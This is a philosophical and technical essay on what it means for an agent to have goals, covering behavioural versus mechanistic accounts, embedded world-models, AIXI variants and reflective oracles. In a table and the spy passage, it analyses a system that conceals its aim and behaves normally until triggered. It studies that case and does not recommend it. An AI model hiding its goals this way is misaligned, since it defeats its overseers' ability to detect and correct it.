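- coherence: the whole system works towards the plan it judges best;
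- flexibility: it adapts the plan when circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of these. A satnav has a little consequentialism, because it sends drivers around traffic jams. Ngo says an agent's goals can refer to any concept the agent has, including rules about how to act, so someone who wants to be moral may be thinking about which actions are right rather than about their results. He also distinguishes an agent's own goals from its design objectives, which are whatever evolution or a designer selected it to do well. An insect, for example, can serve its colony without understanding that it belongs to one.

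One reader thought this only hid the difficulty, since a system that ranks plans by their outcomes still needs an objective to rank them by. Ngo answered that his version relies on the system representing the value of its choices rather than the objective itself, but said he didn't know how much of an improvement this was.

A different approach is to ask whether anything is at stake for the agent. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama begin by objecting to the idea that a goal is simply a state towards which a system tends to move. On that view, the main goal of every living thing would be to die, and no system could ever fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal.

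They look for the standard of success in how the agent keeps itself going. The heart's job is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the other organs can't maintain themselves unless it does. Barandiaran and Rama argue that an agent's habits depend on one another in a similar way and together make up its identity. A goal is then a tension that organises behaviour within this network, and the brain needn't encode it explicitly. They set three requirements for goal-directed behaviour:

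1. The goal shapes the behaviour from the start. Someone who comes across a €50 note on a walk wasn't walking towards it, although she does bend down in order to pick it up.
2. The agent can correct for disturbances on the way, or switch to another method if something blocks it.
3. The way the behaviour ends has consequences for the agent. After success it moves on to something else that matters to it. After failure it tries again, changes its method, or gives up in a way that affects what it does next.

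The last requirement excludes most machines. A robot may stop when it finishes a task, or record that it has failed, but Barandiaran and Rama say it remains indifferent to the result.

Their account also bears on how to separate preferences from mistakes, a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann showed simplicity can't solve. Infants between eight and twelve months old make the A-not-B error. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches, but a few seconds later the infant reaches for A.

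Barandiaran and Rama count the infant's reach into A as an error because it no longer serves the goal of getting the toy. An observer could instead say that the infant wanted to reach into A and succeeded. But an infant who only wanted that would then have nothing left to do, whereas one who wanted the toy would still be missing it. Success therefore depends on what the infant herself wants, but an observer still has to recognise the infant's disappointment, probably partly by assuming what infants want.

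### The same behaviour from different machinery

Two systems can behave alike even if only one has an inner goal. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* explains this with an analogy from computer science. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string of symbols one at a time, changes state after each, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. A deterministic automaton has exactly one possible next state at each step. A nondeterministic one may have several, and accepts a string if at least one possible path ends in an accepting state.

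Suppose the machine has to accept exactly those strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1. A nondeterministic automaton can do this with 11 states. Whenever it reads a 1, one of its paths treats it as the tenth symbol from the end and counts off the nine that should follow. A deterministic automaton has to keep track of the last ten symbols, so it needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states. The two accept the same strings, so nobody can tell them apart by feeding them strings.

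*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* therefore gives "nondeterministic" two meanings. A machine is behaviourally nondeterministic if that is the simpler way to describe what it accepts, and mechanistically nondeterministic if its internal transitions really do branch. A deterministic machine that emulates the 11-state one is nondeterministic only in the behavioural sense. (Counting states exaggerates the difference in size, since ten on-off switches have 1,024 states between them.)

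Similarly, a system is behaviourally goal-directed if attributing a goal to it helps predict what it does, as in the tests with the mouse and the cheese. It is mechanistically goal-directed if someone looking inside it can separate a fairly compact goal from a process that pursues it. A program that solves mazes may search them systematically or follow a good set of rules of thumb.

The post conjectures that, if goals are complicated enough and environments varied enough, anything behaviourally goal-directed will also be mechanistically goal-directed. It leaves open how much a system could achieve with rules of thumb that store the results of earlier optimization. In a comment, adamShimi pointed out that the two maze programs wouldn't really behave the same. They might match in every maze tested and still differ in others.

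### Pointing at something in another model

Even an observer who is sure that the goal is inside the agent may have no way to state it. Wentworth describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}_M[\,U(Z) \mid a\,].$$

Here $M$ is the agent's model and $Z$ stands for hidden variables in that model, which the agent infers but doesn't observe. For the woman with the heater, $Z$ is the ghost's comfort. She can estimate it from creaks and draughts and act on that estimate. Her neighbour can't calculate $U(Z)$ in his own model, because nothing in it corresponds to $Z$.

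He might try to replace the goal of the ghost's comfort with one about the creaks and draughts, which are in both models. But Wentworth argues that people care about the hidden variables themselves, not their estimates of them. Someone who wants her friends to be happy won't be satisfied if they just act happy in front of her. If the neighbour made reassuring noises in the attic to please the woman and she found out, she would say he had deceived her.

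The agent's concept usually has a counterpart in the observer's model. A botanist and a child, for example, have very different models of a tree but can both point at it. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents can sometimes guarantee a counterpart, but only for observers who make the same predictions, and the woman and her neighbour don't.

An agent's goals can also influence which concepts it has. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, take this idea from Dharmakīrti, a seventh-century Buddhist philosopher, who held that we group objects as cups because they all serve the purpose of drinking. In their example, someone walking to the park can treat all the routes as the same if she only wants to get there, but if she also wants a coffee on the way, she has to separate the routes that pass her favourite café from those that don't. Amir et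 al. call each such group a telic state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. An experimenter who assumes her subjects divide up a task as she does may therefore misread what they are trying to do.

More formally, Amir and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Two situations are therefore equally good if the agent would do and observe the same things in both, so the woman would have to be indifferent between a comfortable ghost and a perfect imitation of one. The definition may work well for another of their examples, a hungry rat in a maze, but Wentworth's argument is a good reason to doubt that it covers everything people want.

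### When the agent's model changes

The agent can face the same difficulty with its own goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that replaces the model in which its goal is stated. If the woman stops believing in ghosts, her utility function refers to something no longer in her model. Before she can plan, she has to decide whether she still has a goal and, if so, what it is.

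De Blanc suggests translating the goal through a map between the two models. Let $\varphi(s \mid s')$ be the weight that the map gives to old state $s$ as a translation of new state $s'$. The utility of a new state is then a weighted average:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_s \varphi(s \mid s')\, U_{\text{old}}(s).$$

The agent looks for the map between the two models that makes them behave as similarly as possible. Ideally, taking an action in the new model and then translating the outcome would give the same result as translating first and then taking the action in the old model.

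Suppose a robot's old model divides a corridor into four squares, and the robot assigns a utility of 1 to the rightmost square and 0 to the others. Its new model divides the corridor into five squares. No map between the two models fits perfectly, because crossing the corridor takes three moves in the old model and four in the new one. But in both models, the rightmost square is the only one where the robot stays in place when it tries to move right. The map should therefore match the two rightmost squares, so the robot's goal stays almost the same.

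This method is less helpful with the ghost. It always picks the best available map, even if that map is bad, so it will give the woman a new goal whether or not she should have one. It might match the ghost's comfort with the temperature of the spare room, because the two went together in her old model. She could reasonably reply that she never cared about the temperature and would rather save on heating.

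Ngo is more optimistic about goals whose concepts still apply. He imagines someone who leaves a simulation for a similar real world. She would probably still want good food and fulfilling relationships, even though she had been wrong about the nature of everything she had eaten and everyone she had met.

### Four cases that separate the accounts

On all of these accounts, a person walking to the shops has a goal, but the accounts differ on stranger cases. They don't discuss most of the cases below, so many of the verdicts in the table are inferences from their definitions. The last column gives the verdict based on behaviour alone.

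| Case | Search with an explicit objective | Goals in the agent's concepts | Self-maintaining norms | Behaviour alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lookup table that imitates a person | No goal | No goal | No goal | The person's goal |
| Two animats with the same task | Neither has a goal | Neither has a goal of its own | Neither has a goal | Both have the same goal |
| A system that conceals its aim | Has the aim, if it searches for ways to achieve it | Has the aim | A person has it, most machines don't | Has the aim, if it would ever act on it |
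| An agent that pursues something that doesn't exist | Has the goal | Has the goal | Has the goal | Has the goal, if the observer can also attribute a false belief |

Block's lookup table, discussed earlier as a challenge to Dennett, contains a suitable reply for every possible conversation up to some length. It doesn't score its replies or compare them with alternatives, though whoever filled in the table may have done so before the machine ran. The table would be too large to build. If a system can receive ten different inputs at each moment, a table covering 100 moments needs $10^{100}$ rows, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

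*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated creatures, called animats, that had to catch falling blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. Each animat could have two sensors, two motors and up to four elements between them. Fifty populations started with no connections and evolved for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them produced animats with a perfect score. In seven of those 13, signals ran only forwards from sensors to motors, while in the other six some of the connections formed loops.

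Albantakis compares one animat of each kind. An observer can describe either as trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, and the description will never be wrong. She asks whether it describes anything inside the animat. Two inner elements and two motors are enough for a perfect score, and together they can hold at most four bits. In a similar task, a larger version with ten inner elements held only about 0.6 bits about the blocks beyond what its sensors were showing. She adds that such a figure only measures correlation with features an investigator has chosen. It doesn't show that the animat uses the information.

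She then turns to integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness. Its main quantity, $\Phi$, is roughly the information a system loses when it is cut in two in the least damaging way. $\Phi$ is zero for the forward-only brain, because some part of that brain is always unaffected by the rest. In the brain with loops, two inner elements constrain each other, so $\Phi$ is above zero and Albantakis counts the pair as a single thing with its own boundary. Any boundary around part of the forward-only brain would be an observer's arbitrary choice.

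Even so, she doesn't say that the animat with loops has goals of its own. Its inner pair contains at most three mechanisms, and she thinks that goals would require an enormous number. She has found that the two animats differ in whether there is anything there that could have a goal, a difference that none of the three agent-internal accounts covers. On those accounts the animats are alike, because neither searches or understands its task, and missing a block changes nothing for either. Behaviour also can't reveal the difference, because a forward-only brain with enough elements and time could in principle do any task that a brain with loops can.

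A spy might conceal his aim by taking a job as a clerk in a ministry, with instructions to do nothing unusual until he receives an order. In a discussion of *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, one reader raised a similar problem by suggesting that a goal-directed system could temporarily adopt almost any behaviour to deceive people. adamShimi answered that the system must eventually behave in a goal-directed way to achieve its goal. But the order may never come, and the spy may retire after thirty years without doing anything unusual. A better answer is that his policy includes what he would have done if the order had come, so it differs from an honest clerk's. A behavioural account can therefore still distinguish the spy from the clerk, but this doesn't help an observer who has only the thirty years of records.

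The spy also has the aim under the agent-internal accounts. Barandiaran and Rama require the goal to shape his behaviour from the start, but he can meet their other requirements through dispositions he never exercises. A machine with the same hidden instructions would be an optimizer in Hubinger's sense if it searched for ways to carry them out. On Barandiaran and Rama's account, it would have a goal only if failure mattered to it.

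For Barandiaran and Rama, a goal can organise behaviour even when it is unattainable. A migrating bird may head for a breeding ground where changes in the climate have made breeding impossible, and a musician may train for years to play in a famous hall that has since been demolished. The other agent-internal accounts can also allow for unattainable goals, because an agent can score outcomes or make plans in its own model even if the model is false.

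These cases are harder for an observer who describes a goal as a summary of the environment. No state of the house makes the ghost comfortable, so every state gets the same utility and she can't use the summary to predict what the agent will do. She can do better by attributing a belief along with the goal, as McGregor and colleagues do, because she can then describe the agent as believing in a world that has a ghost in it.

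### Whether behaviour is enough

The last column of the table is close to a view that adamShimi defended in 2020. He argued that people want to know whether a system is goal-directed so that they can predict other things about it, such as whether it is safe and how well it competes with alternatives, and that these depend only on what the system does. If two systems behaved identically in every situation but one was more goal-directed, they would differ in goal-directedness but not in safety. He concluded that goal-directedness should depend only on a system's complete behaviour, so that a giant lookup table is as goal-directed as a thinking system with the same behaviour.

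He accepted that engineers would usually have to work out how goal-directed a system is from something like its source code, but he thought the definition itself shouldn't mention the code.

Ngo replied with an analogy to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps us predict whether he will start a fight, but two equally angry people can differ in how dangerous they are, for example if one is tired and goes to bed. So a property can help predict safety without matching it exactly. adamShimi accepted that this probably defeated his argument, although he still wanted to assign the same goal-directedness to two systems with the same behaviour.

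Ngo also thought that defining anger by behaviour would leave out too much. Angry people often fantasise about punching someone, and people can pretend to be angry. adamShimi answered that if a pretender would act exactly like an angry person in every possible situation, the difference doesn't matter to anyone who only wants to predict punches.

Ngo thought adamShimi's objection relied on a case that nobody will ever meet. He didn't see how two generally intelligent systems could behave identically everywhere without thinking in basically the same way, unless one was an infinite lookup table. He compared the objection to telling a rocket engineer that her concept of length is inadequate because it doesn't work for objects travelling at the speed of light. The practical concern is how a system will behave in situations that nobody has observed. For example, the full AlphaGo program searches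 through many possible continuations of a game, while its network can play well without searching. Their games would be difficult to tell apart, but knowing which one is playing helps to predict its moves in unfamiliar positions.

Another reader found a gap in the logic. Suppose I want to predict whether a car will get home tonight, which depends only on how far it travels. It doesn't follow that I should define the fuel in its tank by that distance, because the fuel is one of the causes of the distance. Goals may likewise be causes of behaviour, as they are in a family of accounts that Rajcic and Søgaard describe. The reader added that people are the most important case, since anyone who wants to build a machine that does what people want needs an account of wanting.

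This seems to me the strongest objection, because it applies even to an observer who knows the agent's complete behaviour. adamShimi later called his original post confused. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* makes the weaker claim that anyone who defines goal-directedness by internal structure still needs to know what range of behaviour that structure produces. He also sees more value in asking which beliefs a system would be justified in holding, given its training data and how it learns. Ngo would have little reason to reject either point.

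### Recovering a model from behaviour

Behaviour can nevertheless reveal something about what a capable agent knows. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove this in *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025). They consider an agent that accepts goals as instructions, and they assume that for every goal with up to $n$ steps, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from any other.

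Suppose a robot's arm opens a stiff door with probability 0.7 on each push. An observer who doesn't know this figure tells the robot to push the door 100 times and lets it choose one of two goals, opening it at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. She words the instruction so that the robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen. A robot that always chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve will choose "more than $k$" when $k$ is below 70 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 70 or higher. She can vary $k$ to find where the choice switches, then divide that value by 100 to estimate the probability.

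If $p$ is the true probability of some change in the environment after an action and $\hat p$ is the recovered one, then

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each push takes two steps, one to get into position and one to push, and the first action adds one more, so $n$ is 201. The error is at most about 0.046 for a robot that always does as well as possible, and this limit rises only to 0.065 for one that may succeed half as often as it could. Richens and colleagues also show that nobody can recover these probabilities from an agent that is only good at goals one step long.

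The theorem complements two older methods. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the world, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues recover the model from the policy and the goals. An observer who has any two of the three can therefore learn something about the third.

The goals in the theorem come from the observer, so it doesn't show what the agent would pursue if left alone. The theorem also doesn't show how the agent stores its model or whether it uses one to choose its actions. A lookup table with the same policy would give the same probabilities, so the agent "contains" a model only in a weak sense. Every state in the theorem is visible, so it doesn't help the neighbour with a variable that exists only in someone else's model.

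### Changing a goal from inside

An engineer who finds what looks like a stored goal, such as the coordinates of the sweeping robot's dock, can change it and see whether the behaviour changes to match. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests of this kind to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store goal information and keep it stable.

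Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had already run a small experiment of this sort, reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". They found internal activity that stood for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. The line it then wrote ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they also added activity for "green", the model wrote a new line that led up to "green", although "green" didn't rhyme. They repeated the experiment with 25 other poems, and the model used the word they had added in most of them.

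The change affected both the ending and the words leading up to it, so the model was using the stored word to decide how to get there. In the maze experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, researchers couldn't show that the model used the map they had read from its activity. Hubinger requires that a system represent its objective and that it search. The word "rabbit" meets the first requirement better than the second, since the experiment doesn't show the model comparing whole lines by how well they score. Barandiaran and Rama would also ask whether a line that failed to rhyme had any consequences for the model.

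## Modelling a world that contains the modeller

An agent that plans needs a model of the world it acts in, and an embedded agent is part of that world. Suppose the sweeping robot has to plan tomorrow's cleaning. The workshop contains far more detail than the robot's memory can hold, including the position of every wood shaving. It also contains the robot, whose movements will decide where many of the shavings end up. Nothing in the workshop marks where the robot ends and its surroundings begin. And the way the workshop actually behaves may not be among the possibilities the robot considers. Demski and Garrabrant discuss these difficulties under the heading of embedded world-models.

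An outside observer shares most of the difficulties an embedded agent has in modelling its world. The woman watching the crab on the beach couldn't record every grain of sand, and she had to decide where the crab ended. But she could say what the crab wanted without describing most of the beach, and she could leave herself out of the description because what she wrote didn't affect where the crab ran.

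### When the true world is missing

The usual theory of learning from evidence assumes that the learner starts by giving the true world some probability, however small. This assumption is called realizability or, in game theory, a grain of truth. Bayes' rule can then move probability towards the truth as evidence comes in.

Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses about the workshop door, that it is open on 70% of mornings and that it is open on 30%. In fact it is open on half of them, at random. Each open morning multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 7/3, and each closed morning divides them by 7/3. When open mornings outnumber closed ones by ten, the odds are nearly 4,800 to 1 for the first hypothesis. But eventually closed mornings will be ahead by ten, and the robot will be just as sure of the second. It will keep switching between the two forever. Demski and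 Garrabrant add that a learner in this position may also have badly calibrated probabilities, poor estimates of hidden variables and a wrong picture of what causes what.

One guarantee survives. If $\xi$ is the learner's weighted average of its hypotheses, and $w$ is the starting weight of a hypothesis $\nu$, then for any sequence of events $x$

$$\xi(x) \ge w\,\nu(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log_2 \frac{1}{\xi(x)} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{\nu(x)} + \log_2 \frac{1}{w}.$$

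The logarithms measure a predictor's total error in bits, which is larger when it gave a lower probability to what happened. If the robot starts with a weight of one half on each hypothesis, its total error about the door will be at most one bit more than that of the better hypothesis, however many mornings pass. So it predicts nearly as well as the better hypothesis, even though neither is true.

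An observer can have the wrong hypotheses too. Orseau and colleagues' calculation classified a randomly moving triangle as a device only because the agent hypotheses fitted its movement even worse. An observer who notices the poor fit can add a third family of hypotheses. The robot could do the same if it can think of new ones, but Bayes' rule only shifts weight among the hypotheses it already has.

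### AIXI and its missing twin

AIXI avoids the robot's mistake about the door by considering every computable environment. It gives each program that might be producing its inputs a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits, and drops any program whose output doesn't match the inputs so far. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) therefore presents it as a universal rational agent "embedded in an arbitrary computable but unknown environment". Here "embedded" means only that AIXI interacts with the environment while remaining outside it.

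AIXI's hypotheses do not include an environment that contains a second AIXI. All of its hypotheses are lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approach each of their probabilities from below with estimates that never go down. AIXI's weighted average of them is lower semicomputable too. But AIXI also has to find the best action, and Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the resulting agent is not lower semicomputable. Nothing therefore guarantees that either AIXI will learn to predict the other.

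*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls AIXI limit-computable. This would mean that a program could produce guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's action, although nobody could tell when they had settled. According to Meulemans and colleagues, only a version of AIXI that accepts nearly optimal actions is limit-computable.

Demski and Garrabrant's main complaint about AIXI is that it explains intelligence only by making the agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about. They don't think AIXI has to assume a computable world. By the inequality above, AIXI predicts almost as well as any computable predictor, whatever the world is like. But the existing proofs that its actions are good assume realizability.

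### Adding the agent's actions to its model

The most direct fix is for AIXI to predict its own actions along with its inputs, as one sequence produced by one program. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Researchers had usually assumed it would fail, but nobody had proved it.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in about the simplest environment possible. The agent outputs a 0 or a 1, and the environment returns the same digit. For some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably confident of this rule, and the probability it gives to the environment having copied every action so far falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI can't fail in this way, because copying is one of its hypotheses. If that hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,000, the probability never falls below 1/1,000.

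Unlike AIXI, joint AIXI weights a hypothesis by how well it predicts the agent's actions as well as its inputs. So a hypothesis that describes the environment perfectly can still lose weight if it predicts the actions badly.

This result is limited because it depends on an adversary choosing the actions, and the sequence has to be uncomputable. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether Joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments.

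They also prove that rescaling the probabilities in AIXI's usual average at each step, so that they add up to 1, lets the predictor eventually learn any deterministic environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. Without rescaling, the probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Whether a similar result holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

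An earlier theory by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring goes further, and in its most extreme form treats the agent as just some of the bits in the computation that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures all the problems of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it measures an agent's intelligence from the position of a super-intelligent designer who chooses which agent to place in the universe but doesn't have to fit inside it.

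### Whether an agent can contain an exact model of its world

Demski and Garrabrant write that "an agent can't fit inside its own head". The agent is part of its environment, so a fully detailed model of the environment would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would have to be as big as the agent. In his post about goal-directedness, adamShimi made a similar argument. A perfect model of the world would have to represent itself, including that representation, and so on without end, so the model can't be exact.

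Vladimir Nesov objected in the comments that this sounds like a proof that quines don't exist. A quine is a program that prints its own complete text. The trick also works in English:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction. It only has to include a copy of its first half, because the rule for using that copy produces the rest. Programs can obtain their own source code in the same way, so a complete self-description doesn't have to be infinitely long.

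Nesov then argued that a part can be bigger than the whole. Suppose the world is a program $W(A')$ that contains the agent, a program $A'$. Let $A$ be a program that always behaves exactly as $A'$ does but has a different text. $A'$ can't contain the full text of $W(A')$, because it is only part of that text, but $A$ can. If $W(A')$ is 1,000 lines long and $A'$ takes up 200 of them, $A$ may be 1,100 lines long and include the entire world program. An agent that thinks of itself as $A$ then has an exact model of its world, though it may still have to work out that $A'$ is itself.

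adamShimi replied that he had only meant to summarise the original article. Nesov found the article's wording sloppy but granted that "in every detail" does some useful work there.

Nesov is right that a recipe for a world can fit inside that world. Conway's Game of Life has a rule that fits in a few sentences, and some enormous starting patterns have short descriptions. A chess machine built from cells in such a pattern could store the rule and the pattern's description, which together would exactly describe its whole world, including itself.

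The slogan is more accurate when the robot has to know the present state of the workshop, whatever that state is. Suppose the workshop's state takes 30 bits to specify, 10 of which specify the robot's memory. The workshop has about a billion possible states and the memory has 1,024, so on average each state of the memory has to represent about a million states of the workshop. A quine doesn't get around this limit, because it reproduces one text that its author fixed in advance.

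Time is a further obstacle. Suppose the chess machine tries to predict what it will do in the next minute by running its recipe forward cell by cell. The simulation has to include the machine running the simulation, which includes another simulation, and so on, so the calculation never reaches an answer, however fast the machine is. If the machine is built to do the opposite of whatever it predicts, no method will give it a correct prediction before it acts.

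John Wentworth finds self-reference only in models, not in the world itself. He accepts that a model of his world has to contain a copy of itself, and he thinks the tricks behind quines make such a model fairly easy to write down. Its owner then has to use lazy evaluation, working out a part of the model only when a question requires it. The robot's model could have an entry for the robot, and within that an entry for the robot's model, but the robot would not work out the inner entry unless it needed to. It then matters which questions the robot can answer this way, and how quickly. Judging by how game theory works, Wentworth expects that it could efficiently answer many questions about what would be best, but he doesn't know how to design a procedure that is both correct and certain to finish. adamShimi agreed that he had confused how much work it takes to expand a model with whether one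 can be defined.

Demski and Garrabrant come close to this position. They allow that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the starting conditions but work out the consequences only very roughly. They call this logical uncertainty. Standard Bayesian theory does not allow for it, because the theory assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. If an agent with limited computing power simply updates on each new theorem it proves, its beliefs can swing about like the robot's beliefs about the door. Logical induction, an early attempt at a better theory, requires only that nobody can exploit the agent's beliefs with bets that are quick to work out.

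An observer outside the grid avoids the endless simulation, because nothing she simulates includes her. But she is still uncertain about the consequences of what she knows, as she was with Dennett's chess computer.

### Summarising oneself by a goal

The observer's solution might also work for the agent. The observer can say "it wants the floor clean" without describing the robot's map of the workshop or its map of that map. adamShimi hoped an agent could compress its model of itself in the same way. If the robot put "I want the floor clean" into its map in place of a copy of itself, the series of maps within maps would end there.

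People do something like this. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who plans a driving route before visiting a new city, but doesn't plan every step they will take there. The traveller relies on their future self to want the same things and work out the rest.

This saves space, but it may not save time. To predict from its goal where it will be at noon, the robot has to work out where it would be best to be at noon, which is the same planning it will do when noon comes. An observer with a fast computer and nothing else to do can do that planning in advance, but the robot can't do all its future planning now. So the summary is most useful for predicting results. The robot can expect the floor by the lathe to be clean by noon, and tell the carpenter so, without knowing which way it will go round the bench.

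Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI by Elliot Catt and colleagues, does roughly the reverse. It keeps a weighted average of many policies it might be following, and adjusts the weights as it observes its own actions. It plans only its next action, choosing the one that would lead to the best results if it then behaved as this self-model predicts. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the way people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following. The self-model is a record of habits with no separate statement of a goal. Such a record takes longer to write down than a goal, but it can be read without solving a planning problem.

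Describing the robot by its goal also leaves out its mistakes. An observer can add that the robot is wrong about where its dock is. The robot can't add this to its model of itself, because once it knew where the dock was, it would no longer be mistaken. It can only assign some probability to being wrong about something.

An embedded agent also needs a reason to trust its future self. The standard Bayesian framework doesn't let an agent trust that its future self will act rationally without knowing exactly what that self will do. Demski and Garrabrant describe two ways that attempts to allow this looser trust fail. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust the conclusions of their own reasoning are inconsistent, while those that do so without any reason may put a task off forever. For example, a robot might reason every day that because it wants the floor clean, it will clean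 it tomorrow and can rest today. Researchers have solved this problem only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that try to do well enough rather than as well as possible.

adamShimi also asked why an agent had to model its own insides at all, when it could treat itself as a black box. Wentworth answered that it would still need to know how its outputs affected its inputs, or it could predict nothing that its own actions might change. He also didn't want a model that would make him ignore a scan of his own brain because he had declared its contents off limits. A goal seems to be a good summary for an agent to begin with, provided that it can look behind the summary when it has to.

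### When the agent models the observer

Some agents, unlike a crab, can read what people write about them and change their behaviour in response. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately choose a different route, so no map can be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows.

The mapmaker can still describe what the builders want. If she prints "they will avoid whatever route this map shows" in the margin, the statement remains true after they read it. In this case, a description of their goal is more likely to stay true once published than a prediction of their route, because the goal already includes how they react to the map. This won't always hold, since people sometimes change their aims when they see them in print.

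The physicist David Wolpert has proved a limit on mutual inference that no amount of memory or speed can remove. If two devices answer yes-or-no questions that can be chosen independently, they cannot both be able to correctly answer every such question about the other's answer. Suppose the first is asked, "Will the other device answer yes?", and the second is asked, "Will the other device answer no?" To be correct, the first must give the same answer as the second, but the second must give the opposite answer to the first, so they cannot both be correct.

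Suppose two observers are each asked about the other's answer. The first is asked whether the second will answer yes, and the second is asked whether the first will answer no. If the first answers yes and is right, the second also answers yes, which is wrong because the first did not answer no. If the first answers no and is right, the second also answers no, which is wrong because the first did answer no. At least one of them must therefore be wrong, so they can't both infer each other. One may still be able to infer the other, so the problem doesn't arise for someone watching a crab, where only the person needs to infer what the other will do.

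An observer who attributes a goal to herself is on both sides of this relation. Suppose a woman tells herself that she wants to be in bed by ten. Saying so may help her to do it, or may make her feel like staying up. Let $p$ be the probability she gives to keeping her resolution, and $r(p)$ the probability that she keeps it once she has formed that opinion. Her view of herself is accurate only if

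$$r(p) = p.$$

If $r$ changes smoothly, there is always at least one such value, and there may be several. If she is perfectly contrary, staying up whenever $p$ is above one half and going to bed whenever it is below, the only possible solution is exactly one half, and she would have to decide by something like a coin toss.

### Reflective oracles

Coin tosses can also help two agents to model each other. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match; otherwise the second wins. The two devices above were in effect playing this game, with yes and no for heads and tails. If each player's program predicts the other's choice by running the other's program, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on without end, so neither player ever shows a coin.

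Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed replacing the simulation with a question. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers they couldn't compute themselves. Ordinary oracles answer questions about programs less powerful than those that consult them. A reflective oracle also answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. A program gives it a description of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$, and asks whether $T$ shows heads with a probability above $p$. If $T$ always gives an answer, and $q$ is its real probability of showing heads, the oracle's answer is

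$$O(T,x,p) = \begin{cases} \text{yes} & \text{if } p < q \\ \text{no} & \text{if } p > q \\ \text{yes or no at random} & \text{if } p = q. \end{cases}$$

Suppose a program $T$ queries the oracle on whether $T$ is more likely than not to output heads, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, $T$ outputs heads with probability exactly one half, and the definition allows a random answer in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle satisfies the definition for all programs at once.

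A player can now find the probability of an opponent's move by asking whether it is above one half, then above a quarter or three quarters, and so on. Ten questions narrow it to a range about a thousandth wide, without her having to run the opponent's program.

Using such oracles, Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best strategies for players who are uncertain which member of the class they are facing. Each player therefore considers the others' actual strategies possible. When players repeat a known game forever, they come to play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the next round end up showing each side about half the time. Catt and colleagues had assumed without proof that there is a class of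 policies that includes the one Self-AIXI follows, and the construction also provides such a class.

These results depend on the players having unlimited computing power. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approach their answers, but a player would never know whether its current approximation was good enough. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, partly because it is easier to approximate than AIXI itself. They say its serious limitation is that it is still a model of unbounded intelligence, and that it isn't clear how such an agent would handle improving itself.

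The players also have to use the same oracle. Suppose two people meet in a narrow corridor, and each goes left if the other is more likely than not to go left. An oracle can consistently have them both go left, both go right, or both choose at random. If one person's oracle has them both going left and the other's has them both going right, they collide even though each person's beliefs are consistent. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that everyone shares one oracle. They speculate that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. It is easier to defend when an agent is only predicting itself.

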